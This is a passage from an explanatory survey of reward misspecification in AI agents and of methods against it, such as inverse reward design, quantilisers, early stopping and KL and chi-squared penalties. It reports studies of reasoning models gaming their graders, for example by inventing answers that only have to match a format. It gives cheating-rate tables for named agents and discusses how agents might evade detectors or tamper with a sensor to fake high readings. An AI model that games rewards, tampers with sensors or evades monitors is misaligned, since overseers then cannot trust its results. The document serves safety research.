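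Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, saw this in 12-by-12 grids, where two strongly cautious planners kept the robot close to its starting point. A milder rule, which subtracted the variance of the possible rewards from their average, did better. It still lost a lot of reward while the robot was unsure, which is when caution is most needed, and the loss disappeared only when an ordinary planner was also making the best choices. Liampas also warns that a heavy penalty on variance could make a robot prefer an action that is certain to do harm. For example, the new rock's value has an average of 10 and a variance of 400, so this rule scores it at 10 − 400 = −390, while an action that is certain to lose 5 points scores −5.

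Like the household robot's second look at a possible bed, a second look at the rock helps only if the rover doesn't know what the rock is. It can't show what the rock is worth to the company. Averaging or shrinking the readings doesn't help either, since the sensor may be perfectly accurate. The company could limit the damage by applying the worst-case rule only to actions that are hard to undo, such as digging, and letting the rover measure anything.

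*GIFT* (2026) uses a language model to infer from a person's demonstrations what they were trying to achieve. The model then matches each new situation to a training situation that is equivalent for that purpose, if there is one. This lets the robot value an unfamiliar object instead of avoiding everything new. But a mistaken match, such as treating lava as red soil, would hide the uncertainty that kept the Lavaland robot safe.

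Designers can also build in caution during training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) aims to make an agent learn less from rewards that are probably wrong. It defines reward hacking as a proxy reward far above the true reward for some action in some state. By that definition, a proxy that is 100 points too high everywhere counts as hacking, although in runs of fixed length it would lead to the same behaviour as the true reward.

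### Asking the designer

An agent that can identify what it is uncertain about can query the designer. In the small case, the designer could look at the map with the lava shortcut and choose a weight for lava again. Choosing −10 would raise the probability that lava is dangerous from 50 percent to more than 99.9 percent, while leaving the weight at 0 would lower that probability to 11 percent.

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) ask the designer to pick the best reward from a short list. Their example is a program that buys flights for a customer who dislikes both stops and overnight travel. The customer adjusts the reward until the program picks a $7 daytime nonstop flight, but forgets to penalise overnight flights. Plain inverse reward design can't discover the omission, because the customer's written reward shows only which flight was best. The new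 method offers two rewards, one that would select a $6 overnight flight and one that would select an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the customer's favourite, but the choice between them reveals how much the customer minds flying overnight.

In simulations with 20 features per flight, as few as five questions, even with randomly chosen short lists, led to better choices in new situations than plain inverse reward design. A short list also makes the normalising term quick to compute, since the sum covers only the rewards on the list. The simulated customers answered according to a known true reward, with occasional random mistakes, which is easier than judging a list of weights by eye.

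Designers can also write a separate reward for each training environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) combines these rewards as independent evidence of the goal. In tests with a grid world and a robot arm, people took 51.4 percent less time than when they had to find one reward for all environments, and the resulting plans lost 69.8 percent less true reward in new environments. The grid-world participants saw the correct path and only had to find a reward that produced it. That study therefore measured how well people adjust weights, not whether they remember everything they care about.

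To find what designers have forgotten, He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have the program choose the test environments. For each candidate environment M, it estimates

information gain = H(w) − E[H(w) after the designer's answer in M],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the true weights. It shows the designer the environment with the highest gain, the designer revises the reward, and the cycle repeats. In the small case, another map without lava would have no effect on the uncertainty about lava.

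They tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, the method reduced lost reward faster than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones. One environment it proposed was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash. Fourteen robotics experts from the team's university then designed rewards. Rewards from the new method led to the fewest violations of seven driving tests, such as collisions and leaving the road. Some of the proposed environments exposed near misses that violated none of the seven tests, so a search for violations alone would have overlooked them.

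The program can propose only environments that its simulator can generate, so it will never propose one containing lava if nobody has put lava in the simulator. Liampas's robots avoid part of this problem by storing the environments they encounter in use and asking about them in batches. When new terrain features appeared with each batch, the robots needed about 40 updates to reach the best behaviour, compared with at most 30 when every feature was present from the start. But the robot's list of features already had places for the new ones, set to zero until they appeared, so the robot could still describe what it found.

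### When the true reward is missing from the list

All these methods choose among candidate rewards, so they can't find a true reward that isn't among them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. A linear formula in those three numbers probably can't separate good ground from bad. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that researchers still commonly assume linear rewards because this assumption makes the inference manageable.

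The restriction isn't essential. Mindermann and colleagues asked only about linear rewards but recovered a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features. This works because the robot learns from the behaviour that each reward produces, and the candidates for the true reward can be more complicated than the proxies. But a richer formula doesn't help if the sensors miss what matters. An ore rover that carried only PIXL couldn't represent a direct reward for carbon, because PIXL can't detect it.

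Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, question whether a single true reward must exist. In their example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, but the designer confuses the two, so any reward that looks right to the designer leads the robot to the unsafe state. They conclude that the robot should infer which states the designer expects it to reach or avoid.

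The example works only if the reward is for pressing a switch. A reward for reaching the safe state would produce the right behaviour whichever switch leads there, in line with Russell and Norvig's advice to reward the state of the world one wants. The objection is stronger for agents that search with sensors, because they often have to be rewarded for readings. If the ore company's designer is wrong about which reading indicates ore, the rover will learn which reading the designer wanted but not that the designer wanted ore.

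*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true reward as unknown. It makes the related assumption that, once the true reward is fixed, the proxy doesn't depend on the environment in which the agent acts. Such a proxy can't include allowances for the particular hazards of that environment.

### Mistakes about what the designer could have done

The formula for P(w̃ | w*) treats a designer's errors as random, but overlooking lava on the training map is a different kind of error. In the small case, if the training maps had included the lava map and the designer hadn't noticed the robot crossing the lava, the robot would treat the weight of 0 as approval and put the probability that lava is dangerous at only 11 percent.

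The method also assumes that the robot knows which proxies the designer could have written. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) illustrates how this kind of assumption can fail with a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that the shopper likes paying more. Similarly, if the ore company's software offers scores only for iron and brightness, a designer who picks iron hasn't rejected copper.

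Freedman and colleagues measured the effect with simulated people who demonstrated routes through grids containing lava. Each person picked the best route from a limited set, but the robot assumed they were choosing from a different set. Regret here is the true reward lost because the robot didn't know the person's real options.

| Person's options and the robot's assumption | Average regret | Highest regret |
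|---|---|---|
| Best route available to the person, sets partly overlap | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| Best route unavailable, robot's set includes all the person's options | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| Best route unavailable, sets partly overlap | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The high average in the last row comes largely from a few cases, and one of the 24 accounts for half the total. In such cases the robot can infer the opposite of the truth. For example, a person might have only two routes, both poor, and pick the one with slightly less lava. If every other route in the robot's set is shorter and has less lava, the robot concludes that the person likes long routes and lava.

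Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, which is more likely to include something worse than what the person chose. For inverse reward design, a larger set also requires computing more plans for the normalising term. Mindermann's short lists avoid both problems because the robot chooses which options the designer sees. A designer can still overlook an item on the list, as the shopper overlooked the cheaper peanuts.

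## Limiting how hard the agent optimises

Inverse reward design can go wrong if the true goal is missing from its list of candidates. Designers can instead keep an imperfect proxy and limit how hard the agent optimises it, without naming each exploit in advance. But this limit is useful only if optimising a proxy harder tends to make the true outcome worse.

### Larger networks and sudden drops

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine flawed proxies in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, and in the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy they trained policies of different sizes, the largest with at least a hundred times as many weights as the smallest. For five of the nine proxies, larger policies earned less true reward, and for four of those five the drop was sudden.

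One of the sudden drops came from the blocked on-ramps that Laidlaw and colleagues later studied. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, and only larger ones learned to stop on the ramp. Testing only the smaller networks would have given little warning of the drop.

The count of five depends partly on which objective researchers treat as the true one. In the insulin simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk, which was the proxy, but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they took low cost as the true objective, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues later used health as the true objective and made low cost part of the proxy. In Riverraid, larger networks mostly flew better, and the proxy and true reward rose together.

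Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. Their detectors ran the suspect policy and compared its action probabilities with those that a trusted policy with acceptable results would give in the same situations. The detectors' AUROC for telling bad policies from good ones ranged from 45 to 89 percent, where 50 percent is chance. Each of the three detectors fell below 60 percent on at least one of five tests, and each test contained only 10 to 23 policies. An agent trained against such a detector might also learn to evade it, like the one that nudged its blocks a little at a time.

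### Reasoning models and current cheating rates

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of language models. In each pair, developers had trained the second model from the first using reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards answers that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. All eight test settings offered a way to score well without doing what the user wanted. In one, a model has to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The scoring program checks only the format of the answers, so a model can game it by inventing an answer.

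The further training raised the average rate of gaming by 32 to 170 percent. The relative increase averaged 301 percent in coding tasks and 43 percent in the others. Some of the increase came from greater competence, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them. Giving a finished model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models tested this way gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but for three the difference was within the margin of error.

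Other kinds of training can evidently lower the rate. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives results for more models and says the company repeats each test five times.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
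| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Capability alone does not determine how often a model cheats, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as its less capable predecessor, Opus 5. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the order at the top of the table is uncertain, but the gap between the top and the bottom is clear. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK AI Security Institute came to a similar view from its own tests, attributing much of the cheating to the details of a model's training and not just to its capability.

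Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11 percent, and the next-best model cheated 39 percent of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

These are all software tasks, and none involves searching with a sensor. For the ore rover, they suggest only that more training on a flawed score can increase gaming, and that the size of the effect depends on the rest of the training. Pan's simulations are closer to the rover's situation because their policies trained on the flawed proxy itself.

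### Quantilisers

The simplest limit is to stop the agent from always picking the action with the highest score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced a proposal of this kind by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at that institute. Her "quantiliser" chooses an action in four steps:

1. It starts with a base policy that gives each possible action a probability, such as the choices human operators tend to make.
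2. It ranks the actions by their proxy score.
3. It keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to the base policy's probabilities.

The actions it keeps become 1/q times as likely as before, and no action gains more than that. If D(a) is the base policy's probability of action a, Q(a) is the quantiliser's, and c(a) is the harm that the action does (zero or more), then

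Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

If 0.1 percent of the base policy's choices do harm and q is 1 percent, the quantiliser does harm at most 10 percent of the time. It reaches that limit if every harmful action scores in the top 1 percent, because harmful actions then make up a tenth of the actions it keeps. An agent that always took the top-scoring action might do harm every time.

The ore rover example shows the drawback of this protection. Suppose the base policy picks a rock at random from a very large field, with the same normally distributed values and sensor errors as in the thousand-rock search.

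| q | Average true value of the chosen rock | Highest possible rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (base policy) | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.2 | 1% |
| 1% | 1.9 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 100% |

The possible harm grows tenfold from each row to the next, while the gain in ore shrinks from 1.2 to about 0.6 and then 0.5. A mild limit therefore keeps a good part of the benefit.

The bound applies to a single choice. If the rover quantilises three choices in a row with q at 10 percent, a harmful sequence can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as under the base policy. To keep the factor at 10, the rover has to quantilise over whole plans.

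Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the true reward as the proxy plus a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part isn't too bad on average under the base policy. This assumption gives the quantiliser a useful guarantee only if there is also a ceiling on how good the hidden part can be. Without a ceiling, rare windfalls could offset equally rare disasters in the base policy's average, and the quantiliser might keep the disasters and drop the windfalls.

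Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks by training networks to imitate only the top-scoring share of recorded human attempts. In one task, a pinball game, a player can keep scoring indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table. Ordinary reinforcement learning gamed the proxy in all three tasks and got less true reward than the quantilisers.

The quantilisers did less well when compared with a network that imitated all the recordings. With q at 1 percent, the quantiliser was much better than this network at making a one-legged robot hop forward. The quantilisers were somewhat worse in the other two tasks, including pinball, even though it was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. A shortage of examples may be part of the reason, since 1 percent of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games.

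### Stopping early

Designers can also train on the proxy as usual and stop before the training does damage. Knowing when to stop is hard because they can't see the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule from geometry.

Expected reward is a weighted sum of visit counts, so a policy is a point in a space with one axis for each count, and a reward is a direction in that space. The possible policies fill a solid with flat walls. Training moves the policy in the direction of the proxy, and if the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the policy reaches a wall, it must then follow the wall, which may lower the true reward.

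Suppose θ is 45 degrees and both rewards have length 1. Away from the walls, each unit of movement raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by cos 45° ≈ 0.71. A wall then turns the policy 60 degrees away from the proxy's direction, so each unit raises the proxy by only cos 60° = 0.5. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy, 105 degrees from the new direction, and each unit changes the true reward by cos 105° ≈ −0.26.

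If the turn is φ degrees, the true reward can start to fall once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. Since cos φ is the proxy's gain per unit of movement, designers can measure it without knowing the true reward. The rule is to stop when

(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < sin θ.

In the example, sin 45° is about 0.71, so training stops when the gain drops to 0.5.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial worlds, including grids and branching trees. As optimisation increased, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of cases. With the correct angle, the rule prevented the fall every time, but it also reduced the reward by between 10 and 44 percent on average, depending on the type and size of the world. In the roughly four-fifths of cases without a fall, stopping early could only lose reward.

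The rule needs an upper limit on θ, and if that limit is too low, the result can be as bad as having no rule. The ore company could estimate the angle by assaying some rocks. If it knows only that the angle is a little less than 90 degrees, training will stop at almost any wall. The rule also protects only total reward, so failures like those of Luo's drawer policy could get worse as long as more frequent success made up for them.

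### Penalising states instead of actions

Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise the agent throughout training for departing from a base policy. The common version is a KL penalty on actions, which compares what the agent and the base policy would do in the same situation, but small differences at each step can add up.

Suppose that a base policy moves a rover one metre left or right at random, and training changes the probability of moving right from 50 to 60 percent. The KL divergence for one step is

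0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.02.

After 100 steps, the trained rover is on average 20 metres to the right, a distance that the base policy reaches in only about 3 percent of runs. The divergence between the two policies' positions is about 2, a hundred times that after one step. A penalty averaged over actions barely reflects this drift, which might take the rover over a cliff. In the insulin simulation, doses only slightly smaller than the base policy's left the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

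Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. They measure the difference with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the average, over the trained policy's visits, of

F_π(s, a) / F_base(s, a) − 1,

where F is the policy's share of visits. A visit that is 100 times as common as under the base policy adds 99 to this average, but only ln 100 ≈ 4.6 to a KL divergence, so the χ² penalty is much harsher on behaviour that is rare under the base policy.

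Their theorem turns this into a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and let g_proxy and g_true be the trained policy's gains over the base policy, in standard deviations. Then

g_true ≥ (g_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r.

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the agent had to stray further from the base policy for the same proxy gain, raising χ² to 4, the bound would fall to (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, which no longer rules out a loss. If the trained policy goes anywhere the base policy never goes, the formula divides by zero and gives no guarantee.

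In the experiments, a trained network estimated the differences in visits. The table gives median true rewards over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Simulation | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
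| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse that followed training on the proxy alone. For insulin and the pandemic, though, the action penalty left the true reward about the same as under the base policy. The penalty on states and actions did better in every case. For insulin, it achieved 86 percent of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, but for the pandemic it achieved only 11 percent.

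These figures overstate how well every method would work in practice, because they use the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward well enough to choose the strength this way could train the agent on it instead. Designers can use the theorem to estimate a strength from the correlation. The penalties on visits also worked over a wider range of strengths than the penalties on actions.

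### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty multiplies the frequency of each attempt by the exponential of its reward, so heavy-tailed errors are a threat because a large enough false reward can outweigh the penalty. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that a KL penalty also can't reliably control an advanced agent if the base policy is a Bayesian model of a trusted policy, that is, a prediction of what someone trustworthy would do.

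Basing the penalty on a prediction of the operator's behaviour can weaken it. Suppose that a careful operator would never smear dust on the ore rover's detector. A KL penalty towards the operator's actual policy would be infinite for that action. But a model trained on a limited number of recordings might give the action a probability of one in a thousand. The penalty for doing it once would then be only ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 times the penalty's strength, and the reward from a detector that reads "ore" for the rest of the mission could easily be larger. In unfamiliar places the model's predictions are less certain, so the penalty may be weakest where it is most needed.

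Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that existing systems were too weak to show exactly this failure, but they trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the result could matter in practice. Their alternative, which is so far theoretical, replaces "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

The penalty can also be too strict. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) examines base policies with too little variance around the action they predict. For two normal distributions with the same variance σ² and averages a distance d apart, the KL divergence is d²/(2σ²). If d is 0.1, cutting the variance from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the penalty from 0.5 to 5. In the experiments, the base policy's average action earned 60 percent of the best possible reward, but shrinking the policy's variance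 made training unstable and slowed or prevented learning.

### Protection against discovery

Quantilisers and penalties need a base policy that is safe and already fairly useful, which a household robot may not have. The VLFM search system, for example, stopped at a wrong object in 19.4 percent of searches. If a quantiliser used it as a base policy, the bound on false stops would be below 100 percent only if q were above 19.4 percent, and would still be 38.8 percent with q at 50 percent.

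A base policy that rarely fails creates a different problem, because people often want a search agent to find what the base policy would miss. The factor 1/q limits good actions as well as harmful ones. If one in 10,000 of the base policy's plans would take the rover to a rich site beyond the ridge, a quantiliser with q at 1 percent will go there at most once in 100 plans. If the base policy never crosses the ridge, the quantiliser won't either, and a χ² or KL penalty would be infinite for any policy that sometimes did. None of these methods can distinguish an undiscovered deposit from an undiscovered exploit, since both are high-scoring places that the base policy rarely visits.

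The company could give the rover a base policy that varies widely, but only in choices where mistakes do little harm. For example, the policy might pick any of 1,000 rocks with equal probability, but always drive by tested rules and never touch the rover's detector. With q at 0.1 percent, the quantiliser would then measure all the rocks and go to the one with the highest reading, but it would never smear dust on the detector.

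Most of the safety in this design comes from the driving rules, and whoever wrote them had to know which actions were dangerous. The design also does not stop the rover from choosing rocks whose false readings earn high scores, because the base policy visits those rocks as often as any others.
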